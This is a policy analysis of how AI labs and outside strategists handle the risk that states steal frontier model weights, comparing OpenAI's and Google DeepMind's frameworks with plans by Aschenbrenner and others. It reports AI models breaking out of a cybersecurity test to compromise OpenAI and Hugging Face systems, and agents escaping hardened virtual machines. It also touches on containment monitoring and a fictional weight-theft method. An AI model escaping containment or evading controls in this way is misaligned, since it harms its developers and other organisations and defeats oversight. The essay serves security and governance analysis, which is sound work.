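On August 18 OpenAI announced that it would revise the whole framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI was responding to Astra and to an incident in which its models broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that, OpenAI was understandably focused on containing its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*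 (2026) defines security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect".

Some of the measures OpenAI took to contain its models also protect them from theft. It cut risky workloads off from the internet, reduced standing access to its systems and began using AI to test its defenses continuously. These steps make it harder for either a model or a thief to move weights out. They do much less against an engineer with legitimate access or a compromised hardware supplier, and the copies that serve customers have to stay connected to the internet. OpenAI also devoted a lot of computing power to containment. It estimated that monitoring its models used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, but gave no comparable figure for protection against spies.

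OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) considers two ways the model could cause severe harm: malicious people could use it, or it could act without authorization. The paper doesn't treat theft as a separate danger or report what became of the extra protections for the model's weights that OpenAI had promised in August.

That omission is serious because many of the safeguards it describes work only while OpenAI controls the model. The company trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and Astra did so in 91.5 percent of OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI also screens conversations, monitors risky accounts and restricts the most advanced hacking abilities to selected users. A thief running a stolen copy could avoid the screening and account checks, and could try to train the refusals away. In one test,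 Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws, or zero-days, and used them in an attack. A model that can find zero-days in well-defended systems would be very valuable to an intelligence service and could also help with the next theft.

OpenAI's handling of the Critical rule is also debatable. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced the revision when Astra might already have reached Critical, and continued the Astra work that met its new controls. It resumed its largest training run on August 28, four days before confirming that Astra was Critical. OpenAI could argue that it followed its own rule because the August controls were the missing standard. In that case, the first Critical security standard it described publicly was mostly about containing models, with one phrase about weights.

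Two later OpenAI posts continue in the same direction. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes training environments without internet access and how OpenAI used AI agents to attack them. The agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and reach the internet. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, and the fixes should also block some routes for thieves. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers sandboxes during research, monitoring inside the company and protection against misuse after release. None of the material since August sets a standard for stopping a state from stealing weights.

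### An exclusion tells more than a promise

If a foreign intelligence service stole the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic, people who had read Anthropic's policy would know that its standard had never covered such an attack. But they couldn't tell from OpenAI's frameworks whether that company had failed to meet its own standard or had met it and lost the weights anyway.

An explicit exclusion sounds worse than a general promise of adequate security, but it is more useful because the government can plan around a gap it knows about, for example by offering the lab help or by not assuming that a lead will last. A promise to use appropriate measures gives it no such information and is almost impossible to break. ailabwatch makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk. That requirement would suit any dangerous model, so it specifies very little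 for a particular one.

OpenAI's actual defenses may be as good as Anthropic's or better. Excluding state attackers from a security standard also has a drawback, because a company can then certify that it meets the standard without ever trying to stop them. OpenAI has made no such exclusion in writing.

The company has reasonable arguments for flexible wording. OpenAI says its examples of safeguards are illustrative, and many of the techniques still need research, so a fixed list could commit it to measures that turn out not to work. Attackers also change their methods, and a lab needs to respond without rewriting its policy. Precise-sounding terms can mislead too. In 2024 OpenAI objected that "airgap", the usual word for cutting a system off from other networks, hides the compromises that a connected AI service has to make. It preferred to state the goal of giving attackers fewer ways to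 get in and fewer ways to get data out.

These are good arguments for flexibility about methods, but they don't apply to naming attackers. Anthropic replaced its detailed list of measures with a general standard in 2024 and still listed which attackers were in and out of scope. OpenAI could do the same by adding one sentence to its framework, such as a statement that the High standard should stop organized criminals but may not stop a state that targets the company. It could still change its methods without revising that sentence. If its defenses justify a stronger promise, it could make that promise instead.

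### OpenAI's answers to the six questions

OpenAI's strategy needs a lead, though less clearly than in 2024. Altman wanted the coalition to stay ahead in models, and Lehane meant his 2025 proposals to strengthen America's lead over China. The 2026 papers place more emphasis on computing power, international rules and a limited period for defenders to prepare. A theft would damage those plans but might not ruin them.

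Neither framework specifies which attackers are in and out of scope. The 2024 description of attackers with "strategic aims" suggests that OpenAI takes state attackers seriously, but it doesn't commit the company to stopping them.

OpenAI also says little about how secure it is now. It claims to be a leader in AI security, but that only ranks it against other companies, which may all be vulnerable. The August 2026 pause is better evidence because it shows that some work with Astra didn't meet OpenAI's new requirements at the time. However, those requirements were mainly about the model getting out.

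OpenAI has no dated target for security that can stop state attackers. Its obligation to halt development at the Critical level could have served as a deadline instead, because the security would have had to be ready before development continued. Astra reached that level, and OpenAI continued development without announcing any protection aimed at states.

OpenAI's record is strongest on how prominently it has admitted the security gap. Altman put the danger of theft first in a strategy article for the general public, which Amodei has not done in any of his major essays. OpenAI weakened that record by later giving theft less prominence. By 2025 weight theft was an example in parentheses, and in the 2026 blueprint it takes up one requirement and part of another.

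OpenAI has response plans for safety and cybersecurity incidents, and it reports to the authorities when the law requires. It doesn't say what the theft of a model would mean for the lead, or whether it would still slow down for safety if China had the same model. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework also gave lower priority to safety drills, in favor of continuous attempts to break OpenAI's defenses. Those attempts may make a theft less likely, but drills test whether executives know whom to call if one succeeds.

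## Google DeepMind's security levels for dangerous capabilities

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, is the only one of the three developers that attaches a RAND security level to each of its main thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Readers can therefore look up which attackers each level is meant to stop, which they can't do with OpenAI's frameworks. Only one of the five thresholds has a level meant to stop states, and Google offers all five levels as recommendations to the industry. But Google has published less that depends on staying ahead of a rival state than Anthropic or OpenAI has, so its weaker recommendations contradict less of what it has published.

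### How a capability gets a security level

Google built its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without added protection. To set each level, Google identifies the main ways a model might cause such harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. It then tests its models for these capabilities. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each level, because models might otherwise improve fast enough to cross that level between two rounds of tests.

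Google then recommends a security level for each capability. The table gives the current pairings from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). "ML R&D" means machine learning research and development.

| Critical Capability Level | What the model does | Recommended security | Meant to stop states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | SL2+ | No |
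| Cyber uplift 1 | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | SL2+ | No |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | SL2+ | No |
| ML R&D acceleration 1 | Has sped up AI development so much that progress is substantially faster than in the past | SL3 | No |
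| ML R&D automation 1 | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | SL4 | Yes, for standard operations |

Only the last row reaches a level meant to stop states, and that level, SL4, is meant to stop only their routine operations. No row reaches SL5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations, although a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams would be an obvious target for one.

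Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's lists of measures. This is reasonable, since RAND warned against treating the lists as a standard, but it makes the levels harder to check. An outsider can't easily tell whether Google has met a goal, even if they could in principle count layers of defense.

### Google's reasons for stopping below SL4

Google is most candid about states in the cyber row, where it writes that models able to help greatly with cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". It still recommends only SL2+ for these models, reasoning that defenders could automate their own work, society could adapt after a theft, and stronger security would slow innovation. Few labs both admit that a state may want a model and explain why they would accept the risk.

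The argument works better for damage from hacking than for the loss of a lead. Defenders can repair software after a theft, but they can't get the stolen model back. A model that good at attacking computers is probably also good at other programming, including the kind that AI research requires. A thief gets all of a model's capabilities together, even though Google sets a security level for each one separately.

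Google argues that the people a model would help most with weapons lack the resources to steal it the way a well-equipped criminal group might. But a capable group could steal the weights and sell them or post them online, and then anyone with enough computing power could use them.

Google's reasoning about AI research is the most relevant to a plan that depends on a lead. Google warns that a stolen model which had accelerated AI development could help a thief "progress to yet more powerful models". It stops at SL3 because it expects the acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into researchers' workflows, which would make the weights alone worth less. This is a good argument if the thief takes only the weights, but the software that connects models to a workflow is usually far smaller than the weights, so an intruder who could copy several terabytes could probably take the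 software too.

SL3 also fits poorly with Google's analysis of the danger. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google notes that most of its threat models for AI research involve "well-resourced threat actors". States are the best-resourced actors, but SL3 is meant to protect against criminal groups and insiders.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, defined five security levels. Level 0, labeled "status quo", meant ordinary industry controls such as multi-factor authentication. At level 1, Google would separate models in development from those in production and lock down the storage of weights. Level 2 would stop people outside the core research team from accessing the weights on their own, unless they had a business need. At level 3, even researchers with that access would have to use hardened workstations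 with extra logging. Level 4 would prevent almost all human access to the weights, using confidential computing and dedicated hardware. Google roughly equated level 1 with RAND's third level and level 4 with RAND's fifth.

The "status quo" label is presumably why Aschenbrenner credited Google DeepMind with admitting that it was at level 0. The label describes "industry standard" controls, so it could refer to the industry as a whole rather than to Google DeepMind specifically. It is still more informative about current protection than anything in version 3.1, which has no such label.

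In 2024, Google hadn't yet decided which capabilities needed which security level. But it promised to put further deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, if a model neared a threshold before protections were ready. The second option let Google avoid a pause, but the promise was clearly meant to keep models from crossing a threshold without appropriate security. Version 3.1 no longer contains this promise, although under that version a model that fails its security conditions would not be acceptable for further development.

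Google DeepMind first paired security levels with dangerous capabilities in version 2.0 of its framework. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the February announcement of that version, recommends particularly high security for models that could accelerate or automate AI development, because Google feared that society would struggle to adapt if such models spread out of control. It adds that building the security "we believe may be needed will take time". This comes close to admitting that the necessary protection didn't exist yet, but the announcement gives neither a date nor a class of attacker.

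Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (September 2025) recommended SL2 for all three kinds of misuse, SL3 for accelerating AI research and SL4 for automating it. RAND designed SL2 to protect against professional attackers looking for easy targets, so this was very modest protection for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Version 3.0 has no equivalent to the top level of the 2024 scale. Google had never promised that level for any particular capability, but the framework lost its strongest protection as Google decided what each capability needed.

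Version 3.1, from April 2026, raised the three misuse rows to SL2+ and did not change the two research rows. It also added two Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for models that could do significant but not severe harm. One is for weapons and the other is for models that might be able to escape human oversight, and neither has a recommended security level.

A less visible change in version 3.1 made the rules somewhat firmer. In version 3.0, Google would accept the risk of a model that had crossed a threshold "if, for example," it met certain conditions on security and deployment. Version 3.1 deletes "for example", so the conditions are no longer just examples. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the GovAI team, notes that version 3.1 was the only version Google published without a press release. Instead, Google DeepMind (2025) added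 a note on the new thresholds to its announcement of version 3.0.

### What Security Level 2+ adds

Security Level 2+ is Google's own invention, with no counterpart on RAND's scale. It starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google gives these examples:

- teams dedicated to insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
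- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

The GovAI post fairly calls the new level a meaningful improvement, especially because the industry increasingly recognizes insiders as a serious risk. Google published its higher standard for insiders 11 months after Anthropic excluded more insiders from its own. The new level also helps a little against states, which often recruit employees.

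Criminal groups and insiders are the attackers that RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop. SL2+ is meant to stop the same attackers but has fewer defenses, and two footnotes in the framework show what is missing. According to Google, SL3 may add measures that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone, harden the infrastructure and stop data from leaving. A rule against accessing the weights alone is among the most direct protections against a dishonest employee. A background check is weaker, since it can't catch someone who decides to sell the weights three years after joining. Google may already have such a rule, but it doesn't include one among its examples for SL2+.

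SL2+ also leaves out operations by states. Anthropic writes this as an explicit exclusion, whereas Google's change log describes the purpose of the new level as protection "against non-state actors and insider threats". Google doesn't specify whether SL2+ should stop an insider working for a state, such as an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

In one of the examples, the simulated attackers may include "Advanced Persistent Threat" groups, the security industry's term for skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time. Many of these groups work for governments. The simulations should help Google find weaknesses, but a promise to run them is much weaker than a promise to keep a state's hackers out, because a company can run the test and fail it.

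### How far the levels bind Google

*Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) and the GovAI post both make the change sound stronger than it is. Rijo's headline suggests that Google increased its actual security, and the GovAI post's subtitle describes Google as committing to a higher standard. Google describes each level as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply" to models with the relevant capability. The body of Rijo's article correctly calls SL2+ the recommended level.

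The recommendations have some force inside the company. If a model crosses a Critical Capability Level, Google will accept the risk of developing or deploying it further only if the weights have the recommended security, or if Google "otherwise" judges the security adequate. Including development is important for protecting an AI lead because the best model is often unreleased. The timing is less strict. Google promises a full assessment of a new model before its first release outside the company, apart from some low-risk trials, but earlier in development it applies its risk process "as appropriate".

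The exception is large because Google may judge security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Openly released weights can't support a lead in models, so relying on the second reason would mean deliberately giving up the lead. The first reason is more troubling because, if every lab measured its security against its competitors', all of them could stay at the same low level and still call it adequate.

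This could happen at the most important threshold, when a model can automate Google's research teams. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that no frontier developer could yet stop the most sophisticated state attackers. If that were still true when Google built such a model, Google could decide that matching its competitors was enough and go ahead without SL4. Google might decide against this, and the framework allows stricter measures than it recommends, but an outsider couldn't accuse Google of breaking its rules if it went ahead.

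Google has a serious argument for relying on the rest of the industry. In its February 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind calls security "a collective-action problem", because one developer's protection achieves much less if others don't match it. Suppose three labs have equally good models and each has an independent 20 percent chance of losing its weights in a year. The chance that a state gets at least one of the models is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. That chance would fall only to 36 percent if one lab made theft impossible, but to about 14 percent if all three reduced their risk to 5 percent.

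So Google is right that labs would remove much more of the danger by acting together. But even in this example, one lab acting alone removes about a quarter of it. If that lab is the only one with the model, as a company with a lead would be, its security removes all of the danger, whatever its competitors do. Google therefore goes too far when it writes that its recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them.

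Google could keep the argument and still make a firmer promise, for example to apply SL4 unilaterally whenever it has a clear lead. Anthropic's policy includes a roughly equivalent commitment to delay when the company is ahead.

### What the Gemini reports reveal

Google publishes reports on how its models compare with the thresholds. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, reached none of the Critical Capability Levels. It came closest in cybersecurity, where it met the alert threshold after solving 11 of 12 challenges in an older test. In a newer, harder test, it solved none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. Google at first couldn't rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the weapons threshold, but later concluded that it had not.

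Under the framework, these results meant that none of the recommended security levels applied to Gemini 3 Pro. Google applies security to all its models, but its own rules didn't require the protection for this one to reach even SL2. A rival without a model as good could still have narrowed the gap by stealing Gemini 3 Pro.

The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers a much newer model. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. Google therefore doesn't seem to have reached the acceleration threshold, and the SL3 recommendation wouldn't yet apply. Like Anthropic's threshold, this one might not trigger if AI tools only made up for research getting harder.

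Google also assumes that nobody else will put much more effort into AI research than it does, which lets it judge from its own experience how much a model speeds up research. The assumption is sensible for most companies, and China's chip shortage makes it more plausible for Chinese ones. It would be less safe if a government stole the model and organized a national effort around it.

None of this shows how well Google protects its weights today. The Argon report's chapter on safety and security mitigations has headings on training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, control of AI systems and trusted access, but none that mention weights. In the framework, Google writes that its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels. That could mean anything from slightly better than SL2 to SL4, and because Google says "may", it isn't actually claiming to exceed them. Google also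 promises penetration tests of its infrastructure, in which experts try to break in, but the framework doesn't include any results.

Google could easily fix this by adding a line to each model report giving the security level of the weights and the date of the last outside test. It already uses RAND's terms, so it could give the level as a number. The GovAI post makes the broader complaint that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgment with limited external accountability, and suggests that Google publish something like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

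### Does Google need a lead?

On February 4, 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", which is Google's clearest statement of that position. They described a global competition for AI leadership and wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together, including on national security.

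This is a fairly mild preference. Hassabis and Manyika didn't say how long the lead should be, what democracies would do with it or what would happen if they lost it. Amodei's entente would use its advantage to make adversaries accept its terms, and Altman's coalition would use its advantage to set the rules for AI. Google has no comparable plan that a theft would ruin.

Version 2.0 of the framework came out on the same day as the statement. The statement describes democracies competing with other countries, while version 2.0 describes security as "a shared global challenge" for all leading developers, which would include Chinese ones. The announcement of version 2.0 doesn't mention theft by states or suggest that protecting weights would help democracies stay ahead, though one sentence could have connected the two documents.

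Google's March 2025 proposals for the US government's AI Action Plan were also about American leadership, but mostly in commerce. Google wanted more energy for data centers, funding for research and wider government use of AI. It asked for a balanced approach to export controls and complained that the rules at the time overburdened American cloud companies. Google sells cloud services around the world, so it had a commercial interest in looser rules. Still, if its strategy had depended on keeping computing power away from rivals, it would probably have asked for tighter rules, as Anthropic did.

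Hassabis has also repeatedly called for international cooperation. He has proposed a joint research center for advanced AI modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects. Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) likewise emphasizes preparation and collaboration with the wider AI community. If countries shared the most advanced research, a rival with an equally good model would be a partner, and theft would matter less. Until then, security would matter a great deal, because a government would be reluctant to open a joint laboratory with a country that had just stolen its best model.

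Google treats a large lead as a possible danger. The Gemini 3 Pro report lists large gaps in the automation of AI research as a source of "destabilizing geopolitical forces" and concentrated economic power. Anthropic has similar worries about the balance of power, but it also argues that democracies should be ahead, an argument Google's technical documents don't make.

Google therefore relies less on a lead than Anthropic or OpenAI does, so its modest security recommendations contradict its strategy less. It can't fairly be accused of building a strategy on a lead it fails to protect. But officials in Washington who count on an American lead are counting partly on Gemini, and a state that can't steal from Anthropic or OpenAI may try Google instead.

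### Google's answers to the six questions

Google would like democracies to lead in AI, but its published plans don't depend on that. Most of the framework would make as much sense for a company in second place, and Hassabis's proposals for shared institutions would work better if no country were far ahead.

Readers can infer from the RAND levels which attackers are in scope. States are out of scope for four of the five capabilities, and for the fifth Google recommends protection against states' standard operations. This is clearer than OpenAI's general promises but less clear than Anthropic's list, especially about insiders who work for a state.

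Google is least candid about its current security. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework doesn't say which security level Google meets, and the earlier "status quo" label was at best a partial admission. Anthropic has said outright that it can't defend against the most capable states. Google may have better protection, but it hasn't given the public a way to check.

Google DeepMind sets no target date for stopping state attackers. It recommends SL4 once a model can automate a research team's work, but Google could postpone SL4 by judging other security measures adequate.

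Google's warnings are much easier to find than those in an appendix at the end of a long risk report, because the security levels and the reasons for them are in the main tables of a 20-page document. A policymaker who opened the framework would soon see that states might want a model with dangerous cyber abilities and that Google recommends only SL2+ for it. But someone who read only the statement by Hassabis and Manyika would learn nothing about theft.

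Google says more about the consequences of a theft than about how it would respond. It writes that the theft of a model that speeds up AI research could have "long-lasting consequences" for society's ability to govern AI, and that the theft of one that automates the research could be catastrophic. It aims to inform governments if a model that has crossed a threshold poses a serious risk to the public that Google hasn't brought under control. A stolen model might meet that condition, but Google sets no deadline for reporting it and doesn't say whether it would change the pace of its own work.

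## Plans from outside the labs that put theft at the centre

Writers outside the labs can call lab security poor without admitting to any failure of their own. Three well-known texts from 2024 and 2025 assume that a capable state can gain access to the leading models, but they draw very different lessons. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the US government to help secure the models. *AI 2027* expects the government to try only after China has stolen one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that trying to keep out a superpower would be a mistake. The Trump administration has so far asked little of the labs, though it has more power over them than any of these writers.

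### Aschenbrenner's crash program

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to stay ahead because, much like Amodei, he thinks a lead would protect free countries and leave time to make AI safe. But in his plan, everything else depends on security. American money, industry and talent count for nothing, he writes, "if China or others can simply steal the model weights". In 2024 he thought the labs were "miles away" from protecting those weights and could barely keep out amateurs.

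He also sets out how much security each kind of attacker calls for, more clearly than OpenAI's frameworks do. On Google's 2024 scale, he puts the protection needed against well-resourced terrorists and criminals at about level 1.5, and against a state like North Korea at level 3. He says a lab would need level 4 to have "even a shot" at stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states.

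His evidence is weaker than his conclusions. Much of it comes from friends, rumors in San Francisco and an unnamed security expert. The strongest evidence is the US indictment of a Google employee accused of taking AI code to China. According to the indictment, the employee pasted the code into Apple's Notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network. If that can happen at Google, insiders are a serious problem everywhere. But code files are small, and the same method would not work for several terabytes of model weights.

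Aschenbrenner's remedy has two stages. First, the labs would copy the habits of secretive trading firms, which they could do on their own. Then, as Chinese espionage intensified, the government would help them build something much stronger:

- data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like secure military bases, including those that only run finished models
- close scrutiny of the whole hardware supply chain
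- researchers working in rooms built for classified material
- security clearances, regular integrity tests and constant monitoring of staff
- approval by more than one person before any code runs
- continual attempts to break in by the National Security Agency or a similar body

An unnamed expert thought that China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its top priority, even if private labs made an all-out effort to protect them. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce China's chance of success to below 10%. Aschenbrenner refers readers to RAND for the technical detail, but in his security chapter he doesn't give a budget, a lead agency or a legal basis for making a reluctant lab comply.

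His historical model is the Manhattan Project. The physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept quiet about a measurement showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, had nothing to check it against, and chose heavy water instead. This is a good argument for keeping ideas secret, but the project is a less encouraging model of government security. Dean assumes from its record that about 0.5 percent of an American lab's key staff work for the other side, or five people out of 1,000. A government project with five spies might not keep China's chances in single digits.

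Aschenbrenner thought securing model weights would take many years, so work had to start immediately if human-level AI was three or four years away. Dean's estimate of 12 months looks much more optimistic, but a lab without top-priority government help should expect to need longer.

Aschenbrenner thought that if security wasn't ready in time, the United States could only press ahead and in effect hand the technology to China, or wait and risk losing its lead. Few plans that depend on a lead answer the sixth question, about what happens after a theft, as directly as his does. He expected China to skip safety precautions once it had the model, and the United States to feel forced to race as well.

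### Is the security worth the slowdown?

Some people object that strict security would slow American labs too much. Aschenbrenner replies in Situational Awareness that a country is better off working at 90 percent speed and keeping its lead than working at full speed and having everything stolen. A lab that accepts the delay alone may lose out to its competitors, but the country gains if every lab accepts it.

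That comparison assumes that theft is otherwise certain. Suppose instead that security slows a lab by 10 percent, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress a year, and that a theft would wipe out a 12-month lead. If security lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points, it saves more of the lead on average than the slowdown loses. With a seven-month lead, the average that Epoch AI found, the threshold is about 17 points, and both reductions are reasonable targets.

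The trade-off looks much worse if security slows the lab more. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that state-proof security would slow both safety and capabilities research a lot. If it halved a lab's speed, it would have to lower the yearly chance of theft by 50 percentage points to protect a 12-month lead, and by about 86 points to protect a seven-month one. Aschenbrenner proposes starting early, because a sudden crackdown would be far more disruptive than gradual tightening. He is probably right, but that doesn't settle how large the slowdown would be. These calculations also leave out the benefit of keeping weights from terrorists, which would justify some of the slowdown even if nobody cared about the lead.

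Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs behind human-level AI to China within 12 to 24 months, which should be testable by now. He expected those labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but Chinese models have stayed only months behind. Leaks would explain this, but so would published research, distillation and good work by Chinese engineers, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

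*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that framing AI as a matter of national security helps to create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner claims only to describe. The objection has some merit. Aschenbrenner calls it a "saving grace" that the Chinese government had not yet grasped what was at stake, and a widely read essay calling AI a decisive weapon that nobody is guarding would probably help it to do so. But the objection applies more to the military language than to the security advice, because a lab can vet its staff and limit access to its weights without describing AI as a weapon.

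### A theft in less than two hours

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, and it says that it is not a recommendation. It is useful here because it had to commit to dates, security levels and consequences. The American company in the story is called OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's protection | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | SL2, enough for low-priority attacks | Behind |
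| Mid-2026 | SL3, meant to stop criminals and insiders | About six months behind |
| February 2027 | SL3 fails when China steals Agent-2 | Has the leading model but few chips |
| August 2027 | Much tighter, with government help | Two months behind |

The theft takes less than two hours. An insider's administrator account gives China control of about 25 servers running Agent-2. The attackers extract the encryption keys by exploiting side effects of how the chips work, then wait for a routine update and copy about 4 percent of the model from each server. Each piece is roughly 100 gigabytes and leaves the data center in a couple of minutes. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects unusual activity, and OpenBrain tells the White House, but too late to stop the theft.

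This route seems too easy for a lab at SL3. Dean, who wrote the forecast's security supplement, says the main challenge at that level is restricting fast connections out of the data center. Yet the data center in the story can send out around 100 gigabytes per second. If OpenBrain had capped total outbound traffic at one megabyte per second, the three-terabyte model would have taken about 35 days to steal. The attackers might have disabled the cap, and a smaller model would take less time, but it seems a fairly simple measure could defeat this particular plan.

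The story also shows why months can be a poor measure of a lead. By August, DeepCent has narrowed the gap from six months to two, but OpenBrain's AI now speeds up its research on better algorithms by a factor of 25, up from 10 in June and 1.5 in early 2026. Six months at the early 2026 pace is worth about nine months of ordinary progress, while two months at the June to August pace is worth between 20 and 50. DeepCent is therefore much further behind in technology, even though it is fewer months behind. The theft helps China, but not enough to make up for its shortage of chips.

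The theft raises the risk of conflict between the US and China. The US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which mostly fail because China has already isolated its systems. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. American officials later ask for plans to bomb Chinese data centers, while some in Beijing urge action against Taiwan. China's overtures about an arms control treaty fail.

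OpenBrain's security improves, but in ways that harm safety. Staff need security clearances within two months, and the company sidelines or fires some who sympathize with AI safety concerns because they might blow the whistle. One spy keeps sending research secrets to Beijing until August, when wiretaps on employees expose the leak. Such secrets take up far less data than model weights. Dean's thresholds are one kilobyte a month for secrets and about two terabytes for weights.

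Polls that Dean took at security workshops support the general picture. Respondents strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, and that reaching SL5 would probably require government help. Attendees are more likely than most people to worry about theft, but they also know more about it.

### What the forecasters changed

*AI 2027* explains in notes added during 2025 that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. A revision in July 2025 moved the median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers 1.5 years later. Later dates would give labs more time to improve their security.

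The forecast for 2026 has held up reasonably well. The Financial Times reported a security level for Anthropic and OpenAI close to the story's SL3, and David Sacks estimated an American lead close to the story's six months. But estimates of the lead rely heavily on models that people outside China can see. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June 2026 that China might well have very good models it was keeping private. A government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it private.

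In the AI Futures Project's later *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China is more than six months behind, has spies in every leading American lab and again steals Agent-2. This time OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American competitors, and DeepCent quickly prepares to release the stolen model under its own name. A release would spread the damage well beyond China, because more people could use the model and OpenBrain would have no say in who they were.

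Lifland, one of the original writers, has since called for a pause and an international deal. If that worked, a lead would matter less, but the negotiators would still need to know that the weights were safe from theft, because a stolen model keeps its value during a pause.

### A plan that expects rivals to get in

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject trying to win through a decisive lead. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that no great power would do nothing while a rival built it, because the rival might gain complete dominance or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

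*Superintelligence Strategy* expects states threatened by a rival's AI project to sabotage it before it succeeds. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States can escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to overt cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and then to missile strikes and wider conflict. The paper puts the theft of model weights on the second step, alongside secretly damaging a training run. Such a theft would ruin Amodei's or Aschenbrenner's strategy, but under MAIM it is one of the ways a rival keeps the balance.

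For the threat to work, a rival must know what the other side is building and be able to stop it. The authors think both are fairly easy. At most companies, they write, a spy needs only a zero-day in Slack, the workplace messaging service, or in the iPhone. They also want to preserve some of this vulnerability through understandings against fortifying giant data centers. These would resemble the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defenses so that neither side could feel safe striking first.

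In their nonproliferation chapter, they seem to ask for the opposite. They want labs to secure their weights, because terrorists who obtained a model could use it to make biological weapons, and nobody can take back weights once they are public. They resolve the tension by asking labs to be able to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but not the most capable states, since "Superpower-Proof Information Security Is Implausible".

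They give several reasons for stopping there. Closing every route a superpower could use might take years. A double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance, so strict vetting would drive talent abroad. The remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated. A rival that could no longer see what the labs were doing might also assume the worst and attack.

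### Do the two halves fit?

On paper, a lab could aim for roughly RAND's SL3 and deliberately go no further, which would keep terrorists out and let superpowers in. In practice, this plan has at least three problems.

The first is North Korea. Hendrycks and colleagues count "small pariah states" among the rogue actors who must not get advanced chips, and note that North Korea has stolen billions through hacking. But they mention only terrorists and insiders in their security target. Aschenbrenner thought stopping North Korea would take the second-highest level on Google's old scale, well above the level needed to stop terrorists. A lab secure enough to stop North Korea would also be much harder for China to enter, so the gap between security that stops North Korea and security that stops China is narrower than the plan needs.

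If China copies an American lab's weights, terrorists can try to steal them from China instead, or China's leading lab might release a version. The American lab's security against terrorists would then matter much less. The plan calls for China to guard its AI chips in its own interest, and the same reasoning could apply to weights, but the plan doesn't make American tolerance of espionage depend on China guarding them.

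Stealing weights could also cause the disaster that MAIM is supposed to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that letting AI improve itself at full speed would very probably lead to a loss of control. A state that stole a model capable of AI research could start doing this too, so two countries would be taking the risk instead of one. Putting theft on the same step as damaging the weights hides an important difference, because damage would stop a dangerous project while theft could start a second one.

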